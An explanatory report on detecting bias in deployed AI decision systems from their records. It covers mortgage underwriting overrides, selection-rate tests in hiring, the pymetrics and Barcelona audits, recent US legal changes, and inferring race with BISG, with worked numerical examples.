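# Behavioural data as evidence for detecting and correcting bias in deployed AI systems

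## What records does a deployed AI system leave, and what is bias in them?

Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra care, who is released before trial, and whose benefits are reviewed. Online platforms use them to choose the posts, news stories and advertisements each person sees. A deployed system is one that real people use, or that is used to assess them, as opposed to one still being tested. Its use leaves records of what it recommended, what people did with the recommendations, who complained and what happened afterwards. These records are its behavioural data. Researchers, regulators and the companies themselves search them for bias, which roughly means that the system treats groups of people unequally.

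The field has never agreed on one definition of bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two early definitions that still underlie much of the work. Statistical parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group, and equalized odds requires the same error rates. Checking either one means counting people in a set of records, so the check depends a good deal on which records exist.

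### The path of one loan application

Home loans are a convenient example because US law requires most mortgage lenders to report their decisions to the government. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) analyse nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 and describe the lending process step by step.

When a would-be borrower contacts a lender, a loan officer or an online form quickly checks their credit score and stated income. The answer discourages some people, who never apply, so a later count of refusals will miss them. The rest submit a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The lender enters the details into an automated underwriting system, software that estimates the risk of default with a statistical model and checks whether the loan fits the rules of a government-backed programme. The most common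 one is Desktop Underwriter, from the government-sponsored mortgage company Fannie Mae. It weighs late payments, existing debt, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, cash reserves and about a dozen other factors. It is not allowed to use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The decision record consists of the inputs, the system's recommendation and the lender's final answer.

A human underwriter makes the final decision and can override the software's recommendation. The underwriter may refuse a loan that the software passed, because the income does not check out or the appraisal comes in low, or may approve one that it failed, because the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment. These overrides are behavioural traces, which are things people did while using a system, without anyone asking what they thought of it. On a news feed, the traces are clicks and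 viewing time. Feedback is what people say deliberately, such as when a refused applicant appeals or a borrower fills in a survey about the service. The outcome record comes last, over months or years, and in lending it shows repayment or default.

These records have different uses. The decision record covers everyone who applied, so it is well suited to comparing groups, but it doesn't show whether a decision was right. An override record shows where a person departed from the software's output, but usually not why. Feedback often gives the reason, but only from people who choose to provide it, and applicants who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to complain about the software.

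Outcome records come closest to a check on the decision itself, but they arrive late and exist only for loans that the lender made. Bhutta and colleagues are also wary of judging bias by default rates, partly because the government guarantees much of the credit risk and partly because racial groups differ in how quickly they pay loans off early. Both factors make a default a poor guide to what the lender gained or lost.

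### Four measures

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay a loan | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 45 | 30 |
| Approved and repaid | 40 | 28 |
| Selection rate (approved ÷ applicants) | 45% | 30% |
| Impact ratio (selection rate ÷ highest selection rate) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
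| False negative rate (would repay but refused ÷ would repay) | 10/50 = 20% | 22/50 = 44% |
| Success rate among the approved (repaid ÷ approved) | 40/45 = 89% | 28/30 = 93% |

The lender approves applicants in group B at two thirds of the rate for group A. US guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though a gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination. The false negatives are the good borrowers the lender turned away, 10 in group A and 22 in group B. The lender's decisions in the table fail both statistical parity and equalized odds.

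Approved borrowers from group B repay slightly more often, which is also consistent with the lender holding them to a higher standard but is weak evidence of it. A double standard would affect borderline cases, and an average over all approved borrowers reveals little about those. If a larger share of group B's approved borrowers were very safe, the group's repayment rate would be higher even under an identical standard.

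A bigger difficulty is that a real lender would not have the figures in the second row, which the example stipulates, for how many people would repay. The 55 people it refused in group A and the 70 in group B never had a loan to repay. Researchers call this situation selective labels. Suppose that only 4 of those 70 would have repaid, rather than 22. Every number the lender can observe would stay the same, but group B's false negative rate would drop to 4 out of 32, or 12.5%, and group A would now appear to be the one treated unfairly.

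People working from the same data can disagree about whether a system is biased because they use different measures. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same chance of reoffending in every group.

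### Why a test before release is not enough

Developers also test for bias before release, which is simpler because they can pick test cases with known outcomes. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that these tests give a narrow view because, after release, the mix of people changes, users adjust their behaviour to what the system does, and someone finds a use for it that nobody planned. For example, a credit model that performed evenly on people who applied in a branch may do worse on people who apply by phone.

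The staff who act on the output are even harder to include in a test. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bias in a model from bias in the organisation that uses it, where recruiters or police officers may treat the same output with more or less scepticism. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the resulting harm depends on how people use the transcript. It is considerable when a court enters the transcript into the official record uncorrected. Raman and colleagues conclude that the organisations deploying a system are best placed to notice such problems.

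In mortgage data, Bhutta and colleagues found that, among applicants with similar recorded risk, underwriters were more likely to overturn the software's favourable recommendations for minority applicants and its unfavourable ones for White applicants. The differences were small, and the underwriters may have had reasons that the data don't record. But testing the software alone could not have revealed these differences, since race is not among its inputs.

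### Are algorithms easier to audit than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that the human mind is more of a black box than an AI system when someone is trying to prove discrimination. People who discriminate may lie about it, and often they do not know they are doing it. The paper cites experiments in which subjects helped a stranger less readily when other people were present, then insisted that the others had made no difference. Statistics can supply some of the missing evidence, but not in a small firm. If the firm has made 10 hires in five years and 20 qualifications might plausibly matter, hardly any two candidates are comparable.

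An algorithm that screens people consists of two programs. The trainer learns from past cases and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. To run the trainer, somebody has to specify which outcome to predict, from which information and on which past cases, and a court can demand to see each of those choices. No manager can reliably say whether an applicant would have passed if one detail had been different, but anyone with access to the screener can change the detail and run it again. Outsiders can also repeat the training. If they get markedly better predictions from the same data and the same target, the firm either trained the screener badly or tampered with the training.

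Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a formula for taking a gap apart. Let D stand for the difference between the average in the advantaged group and the average in the disadvantaged group. Let f be the true outcome, g the outcome that the designer chose to record, h the ideal prediction of g from the limited inputs available, and t the score that the trained system really gives. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

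D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)].

The equation is always true because its terms cancel. D(f) is a real difference between the groups, which the paper calls structural disadvantage. The bracketed terms are what the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training add to that difference.

A lender's scores, read as percentage chances of repaying, might differ by 12 points on average between two groups of applicants. Perhaps 4 points reflect a real difference in repayment. Another 5 arise because the lender trained the system to predict "never paid late" when it cared about "repaid in full", 2 because the inputs omit rent payments, and 1 because the training was poor. Redesign could remove these last 8 points. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, for example, did not consider rent history in 2018 and 2019, but Fannie Mae added it later. Lenders record only stand-ins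 for creditworthiness, known as proxy labels, so separating the real difference from the effect of predicting the wrong outcome always requires outside evidence or an assumption.

The argument also holds only if someone stores the training data, the objective and the screener, and lets others experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They think the cost of record-keeping is bearable, noting that after the 2008 crash US law made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. But search engines and advertising systems retrain so often that there may be no snapshot to go back to, and vendors resist opening up models they sell. Human overrides are visible only where somebody logs them.

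Their argument fits a model that a firm builds for one purpose from its own data, but it fits less well when an employer or lender builds on another company's general-purpose model. The employer or lender then holds no training data, and the model had no single objective such as predicting repayment. Raman and colleagues add that researchers still have limited insight into how choices made in building such models affect fairness in use. It is still possible to test for bias by changing one detail of an application and running it again. But much of the other evidence is missing, so detecting bias depends more on records of how the system treated real applicants.

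### Disparity, cause and injustice

An impact ratio of 0.67 shows that a disparity exists, but not that the system caused it or that it is unjust or unlawful. These are three separate claims, and people on every side of these arguments conflate them.

Counting refusals is enough to show the disparity in the mortgage data. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap that Bhutta and colleagues put at about 9 percentage points. To investigate the cause, they compared similar applicants. Among people with the same software recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. After they also accounted for credit score, debt, the size of the loan relative to the home and other risk factors, it was 2 points. Lenders who followed the race-blind software exactly would still have produced a gap of about 9 points. Some of the gap remains among applicants with the same recommendation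 because lenders and the software often refuse different people.

Either lenders treated similar applicants differently by race, or they could see something missing from the data, such as savings. One test of this ranked lenders by strictness, measured by how readily each refused White applicants with given recorded risks. If minority applicants were weaker on the unrecorded factors, strict lenders should show larger leftover gaps. They did, and the gap among the most lenient lenders was close to zero. In the *Journal of Finance* version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) conclude that differential treatment plays a more limited role than earlier research suggested.

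That earlier research shows how much this depends on the contents of the file. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers loans from 2009 to 2015. In-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference, and the researchers blamed loan officers. Bhutta and colleagues object that the study did not control for credit scores. Lenders began reporting credit scores to the government only in 2018, and the fields they reported before then explain little of the gap.

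A small leftover gap is evidence against unequal treatment of people with equal recorded risk, but it does not explain why the recorded risks differ. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination in the job market, for example, can affect a credit score. They also question whether lenders are always justified in applying stricter rules than the software when the government carries most of the risk. Someone who accepts every figure in the study can still call the 9 points unjust if they believe that a lender should not pass on earlier injustice. Others will disagree because they think a lender answers only for its own conduct, and more data will not settle that disagreement.

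The absence of a disparity is weak evidence that a system is unbiased. Ferrara describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out and the overall rates match. Chance can also create or hide a disparity when groups are small.

A change in the law can alter whether a disparity is unlawful, even if the records stay the same. For decades Regulation B, which implements the main US law on equal access to credit, included an "effects test", under which a practice with a discriminatory effect could break the law without any intent to discriminate if the lender could not justify it. On April 22, 2026 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), issued a rule that removed the test, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule has been in force since July 21, so a car lender with the disparity in the table above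 could have had to justify its practice under Regulation B in June 2026, but not in August. A mortgage lender could still have to justify its practice, because the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still allow claims based on effects, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The position may change again, because fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued over the rule in May, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another suit on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Consumer Finance Monitor expects written arguments in the May case to run until January 12, 2027.

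## What do selection rates reveal about a hiring tool?

Employers in the United States have compared selection rates between groups since 1978, when federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The comparison requires only each applicant's group and the decision made, so it is practical for hiring, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

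### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Suppose a screening tool recommends 500 of 1,000 applicants from group X and 300 of 1,000 from group Y. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for group Y is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. This is below the guidelines' usual threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. The guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), include other exceptions besides small samples. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if a special recruiting programme has made the applicant pool unusual.

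To judge whether luck could explain a gap, analysts commonly use a two-sample z-test. Let s be each group's selection rate, n its number of applicants and p the selection rate for both groups combined. Then

p = (s_X n_X + s_Y n_Y) ÷ (n_X + n_Y)

z = (s_X − s_Y) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n_X + 1/n_Y)].

The square root is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the tool's underlying selection rate were the same for both groups. A z of at least 1.96 or at most -1.96 would then occur about 5% of the time.

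With 1,000 applicants in each group, p is 0.4 and the square root is 0.022, so z = 0.2 ÷ 0.022, or about 9.1, which is too large to plausibly be due to luck. With 20 applicants in each group, of whom the tool recommends 10 and 6, the ratio is still 0.6, but the square root is 0.155 and z is about 1.3, below the 1.96 needed for significance. This isn't evidence that the tool is fair, because even if its true rates were 50% and 30%, z would fall short of 1.96 in roughly three out of four samples this small.

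The ratio alone is even less reliable in small samples. If a tool selects both groups at a true rate of 50% and 20 people apply from each, one group's observed rate will fall below four fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule can lead to large errors, both false alarms and missed disparities.

A significance test alone, by contrast, can flag a small difference when the samples are large. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 47%, z is 4.2 although the ratio is 0.94. Auditors therefore often require both a low ratio and a significant gap, but this can miss large differences in rejection rates. A screen that passes 98% of group X and 90% of group Y has a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects people from group Y five times as often. The guidelines' exception for smaller differences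 could cover such a case.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In a June 9 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An employment lawyer interviewed for SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* noted that the opinion itself did not change the statute or the regulations, and that applicants can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring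 Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

### How totals hide a disparity

A tool can pass both tests on its combined results even if it fails them in every job. In this example, the tool screens applicants for two jobs, and each job has 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group X recommended | Group Y recommended | Impact ratio |
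|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 for Y |
| Job 2 | 30% | 50% | 0.60 for X |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

In each job z is about 2.9, so both gaps are significant. They cancel in the total, but a person from group Y who wanted job 1 was still at a disadvantage. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, gives a similar example of a model that looks balanced on average because it over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs.

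Combining selection rates across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants for job A and 20% for job B, regardless of group. If 80 people from group X apply for job A and 20 for job B, while group Y does the reverse, the tool selects 68 people from group X and 32 from group Y, a ratio of 0.47. There may be good reason to ask why the groups apply for different jobs, but the tool has treated applicants for the same job identically.

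US practice is to compare groups' selection rates one job at a time, which is how employers hire. A vendor's records are harder to handle because they may cover hundreds of employers, and analysts may be tempted to pool the data.

### Four million applications to pymetrics clients

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

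Applicants played 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. A position attracted about 2,400 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

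Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of selection rates in 2023 that combined all positions and employers. They found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined the data. The lowest rate, for Black applicants, was 90% of the rate for White applicants. They then tested each position separately, including only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

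| | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

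At a 5% error rate, 772 tests would produce about 39 significant gaps by luck even if the models treated every group alike. To correct for this, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts from each position's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 772, the second with twice that, and so on. It keeps every position up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. On average, at most about 5% of the positions it keeps should be false alarms.

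For Black applicants, the correction cuts the count from 136 positions to 82. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how common the problem was. But the correction inevitably discards some real disparities along with those that arose by chance, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator deciding whether to look into one employer might reasonably start from the uncorrected result.

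These 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of the total. That share is high for a tenth of positions, perhaps partly because a gap of a given size is easier to confirm where more people apply. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, which is far from borderline. This estimate is probably a little too high, because the comparison is always with whichever group did best, and sometimes a group does best by luck. The corresponding shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

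After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Merging positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of this adverse impact. The merged ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for Black and Asian applicants, and that category contained very few positions. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

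The games contained no overt demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers had examined seven models and confirmed that training included a constraint for this purpose. The later disparities may have arisen because the applicants for a given position differed from the people on whom the company had checked the model. The records cannot confirm this explanation, but they show that the check was not enough to prevent disparities.

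### Missing answers about race

Almost 60% of applicants have no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate total adverse impact. They could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race, and more than half of the 1,746 positions dropped out of the analysis for Black applicants.

This reasoning holds for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be off in either direction. Suppose 200 people from each group apply for a position and the tool recommends 100 from each. In group X, half of the recommended applicants and half of the rejected ones state their race. In group Y, 40 of the recommended applicants and 60 of the rejected ones do. The recorded selection rates are then 50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.8, even though the true rates are equal. If group Y's recommended applicants were instead more willing to state their race than its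 rejected ones, the recorded rates would hide a real gap.

Two details make it less likely that this produced the pymetrics result. Applicants answered on a screen at the end of the games, presumably before they knew the outcome. Employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask at all, so some answers are missing because of company policy, not an applicant's choice. The researchers had no names from which to estimate the missing groups, and they did not try to fill the gaps.

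The study applies a US standard and US racial categories to many jobs that US law may not cover. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

### Rejection by every model

One employer's records cannot show what happens to a person who applies to several companies that use the same vendor. The vendor pymetrics gave each applicant a permanent identifier, so Bommasani and colleagues could count the people its models rejected for every position they applied for.

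The vendor's methods made repeated rejection more likely. The vendor stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so an applicant who had played badly could not try again during that time. The researchers also found 42 models that were each used for positions at more than one company. Someone who applied to two positions that shared a model received the same score for both.

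To see how much repeated rejection luck would produce, treat the decisions as independent and multiply the rejection rates:

P(rejected by all k) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_k).

If rejections were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would give a 0.418⁴, or about 3%, chance of four rejections in a row. In the records, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues did a more careful calculation using the selection rates of the positions each person applied to, and the share of people rejected everywhere was higher than expected for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, got no recommendations. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people.

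Competent screening should produce some excess over chance. If certain applicants really are poor candidates, independent recruiters will all reject them. The study did not measure how good the applicants were, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an experiment published in 2022, in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In the experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as independent decisions would predict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening. The experiment's design weakens this comparison, because the fictitious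 applicants were made equally appealing and recruiters had few real differences in quality on which to agree. Real applicants vary a great deal, so separate human recruiters might also reject many of the same people.

A simulation gives better evidence about what an applicant could do. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each person, so the vendor's system as a whole excluded none of them. Because no one applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to positions that shared applicants with those the person had actually applied for. People had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Real applicants had submitted 1.24 applications on average.

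Impact ratios would miss this kind of harm even if the race data were complete, because a person can be rejected everywhere without belonging to any group that the tool selects less often.

### The Barcelona audit

When an employer sends a vacancy to Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, an analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and draws up a shortlist from the results. Analysts can search by sex and age, but nobody records which filters they use, and the agency cannot see how the platform ranks people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

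Overall, outcomes for women and men were nearly equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those marked as hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Analysts shortlisted women and men at less equal rates.

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
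| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in the worst-paid and part-time jobs but worse in the others. The gap also varied with age. Analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men aged 46 to 55, but the two rates were much closer among candidates aged 16 to 25.

These gaps appear partly because the results are broken down by salary and age, and partly because they concern shortlisting, whereas the near-parity is in hires, a later stage. Even without the breakdown, a yearly count of shortlisted candidates shows women 6.5 percentage points behind men in 2017. The figures for hires are also less reliable, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist. The audit therefore cannot establish whether employers widened the gaps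 or closed them.

By 2022 the shortlisting gap had narrowed to 1.3 percentage points. Over the same period the shortlisting rate for both sexes fell from about 18% to about 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when rates halve. That explains only part of the change. If 18% and 9% were the midpoints between the two sexes' rates, women's rate rose from roughly 69% of men's to roughly 87%. Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or deliberate correction, and leaves open whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed. In either case, an audit in 2017 would have given a very different impression of the service from one in 2022.

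Some of the most striking ratios rest on very few records. Analysts shortlisted 11.9% of men but only 3.5% of non-binary candidates, which is 10 of 285 entries. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. The audit lists only 242 candidates from outside the European Union and reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. These figures are inconsistent, because one candidate out of 242 would be 0.4%. The comparison for non-EU candidates should carry little weight until the figures are reconciled.

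The larger comparisons have weaknesses too. Sex is missing from 24% of records. The same candidate can also appear in many entries, so a significance test that treats each entry as a separate person makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Recommendations, applicant pools and job requirements

Selection rates at the screening stage measure whom a tool recommends, which may differ from whom the employer hires. In the opening example, the tool recommended 500 people from group X and 300 from group Y. If the employer then hired 50 from each, the hiring rates would be equal despite an impact ratio of 0.6 at the screening stage. A manager could also introduce a disparity when the tool's recommendations had none. Bommasani and colleagues do not know how pymetrics' clients used its recommendations, and they cite conflicting research on whether algorithmic advice makes hiring decisions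 more or less discriminatory. Their evidence is stronger on rejections, since few employers with thousands of applicants would reconsider people the model had rejected. This is less certain for vacancies with fewer applicants. In one earlier study that they cite, people in the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

Selection rates also depend on earlier choices that shaped the applicant pool. An employer might select 45% of applicants from group X and 40 of 100 applicants from group Y, a ratio of 0.89. If it then advertises more widely and selects 60 of 200 applicants from group Y, it takes on 50% more people from that group, but their selection rate falls to 30% and the ratio to 0.67. An employer that discouraged all but the strongest candidates in group Y from applying would see its ratio improve. The guidelines make exceptions for special recruiting and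 for discouraged applicants because of cases like these.

A group may be missing from the records altogether. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but Galdón-Clavell found effectively none in the agency's records. They may never have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the data. An audit cannot calculate a selection rate for people who do not appear, so this one could detect their absence only by comparing the records with a labour force survey.

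The hardest disagreement is over what a gap means when the groups differ in something relevant to the job. Suppose a vacancy requires a certified electrician, and 50% of applicants from group X hold the certificate, against 30% from group Y. A tool that recommends everyone with a certificate will have an impact ratio of 0.6. A tool that selects on an irrelevant quirk in how people play a game will have the same ratio if the quirk is equally common in each group as the certificate is. The selection rates are identical, but most people would regard only the first tool as defensible. Some would still object to the first because access to training was unequal, which is a different objection from saying that the tool selects on something irrelevant to the job.

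Neither hiring study can separate these two possibilities. Bommasani and colleagues have no data on whether the games predicted success at work. The training method gives some reason for doubt, since a model trained to tell current employees from random people learns who resembles current staff, and those people may not be the ones who would do the job well. In Barcelona, candidates with more education were about 40% less likely to reach a shortlist than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women were overrepresented among the more educated, so a preference for less educated candidates could lower women's selection rate without anyone considering sex. Galdón-Clavell had no data on skills or experience to test that explanation. In the mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues, recorded risk accounted for most of the difference in refusals, but the records in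 these hiring studies contain no comparable measure.

Experiments with fictitious applicants avoid part of the difficulty by making the applicants alike. From their own experiment, Kline and colleagues estimated that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Because this is an estimate of unequal treatment of similar people, it is not comparable to the 10.6% for pymetrics, which counts positions where outcomes were unequal for any reason, including real differences in suitability. Deciding how much of that inequality was justified would require evidence of how people later performed in the job.

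## How are groups compared when records do not say who belongs to them?

In the pymetrics data, almost 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and many operators know even less about the people their systems assess. US lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for a credit card or a car loan. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes an exception for voluntary answers that a lender uses only to check its compliance with the law. Health insurers often lack data on race because it is expensive to collect and patients fear discrimination, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation.

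The simplest method is to ask people which groups they belong to, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. An operator can instead infer race from names and addresses. This covers everyone but gives only a probability, and it doesn't work for disability. The operator can also have somebody judge how a person appears to others, which makes sense when a decision-maker is reacting to a name or a photo. Another organisation that already holds the group data can also link them to the operator's decisions, if the two can lawfully combine their records.

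These methods don't all measure the same thing. A woman may identify as Black in an insurer's survey but look White to a landlord who sees her photo.

### Inferring race from surname and address

The best-known method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and updates it using the area g where the person lives. By Bayes' rule,

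P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) ÷ P(g | s).

P(g | r, s) is the share of people of that race and surname who live in the area. Public census tables don't go into that much detail, so BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. It can then use P(g | r), the share of all people of that race who live in the area:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)],

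where the sum runs over every race r′.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that an area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its White residents. For someone with that surname in that area,

Black: 0.40 × 0.0002 = 0.00008

White: 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003

P(Black) = 0.00008 ÷ 0.00011, or about 73%.

This is higher than either clue would suggest alone, because the Black share is far above the national average both among people with the surname and among residents of the area. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, it is 17% Black. The area then has 8,000 Black and 10,000 White residents, so it is 44% Black.

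The assumption about surnames can fail. If Black families with this surname live mostly in another part of the country, 73% is too high.

The CFPB used BISG in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. Critics in Congress called the method junk science. Meta later used it in its advertising system. Kallus and colleagues recount that researchers tested inferred race on mortgage data, which included the race applicants had reported, and found that using inferred race tended to exaggerate disparities.

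### Likeliest group or weighted average?

Part of the explanation is what analysts do with the probabilities. The usual approach assigns each person to a group if the probability is above some threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone who doesn't reach it for any group. Chen and colleagues proposed a weighted estimate, in which the person above counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one. The estimated approval rate for a group is then

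Σ pᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that applicant i belongs to the group, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the loan and 0 if it did not.

A hypothetical town with two neighbourhoods and 100 loan applicants in each shows how the two approaches differ. Group A has 70 applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 30 in the poorer one, and the rest belong to group B. The analyst knows these proportions but not who belongs to which group. The first two rows below use approval rates from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second. All gaps are in percentage points.

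| Approval rates | True gap (A minus B) | Likeliest-group estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer: 100% of A, 100% of B; poorer: 0% of A, 0% of B | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer: 70% of A, 80% of B; poorer: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer: 80% of A, 70% of B; poorer: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

In the first row, the likeliest-group method counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B. This wrongly moves 30 successful applicants out of group B and 30 unsuccessful ones into it, and both errors widen the gap. Weighting gives the right answer because the lender treats the two groups equally within each neighbourhood.

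If neighbours from different groups fare differently, weighting is also wrong. Its error is

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(member, approved | area)] ÷ P(member).

The covariance is positive in areas where members of the group do better than their neighbours. Weighting divides an area's approvals in proportion to the size of each group, so it counts some of the favoured group's approvals as the other group's. In the third row, it gives a gap of 22 points when the true gap is 30. This is a serious weakness in a test for discrimination, because investigators are looking for unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours.

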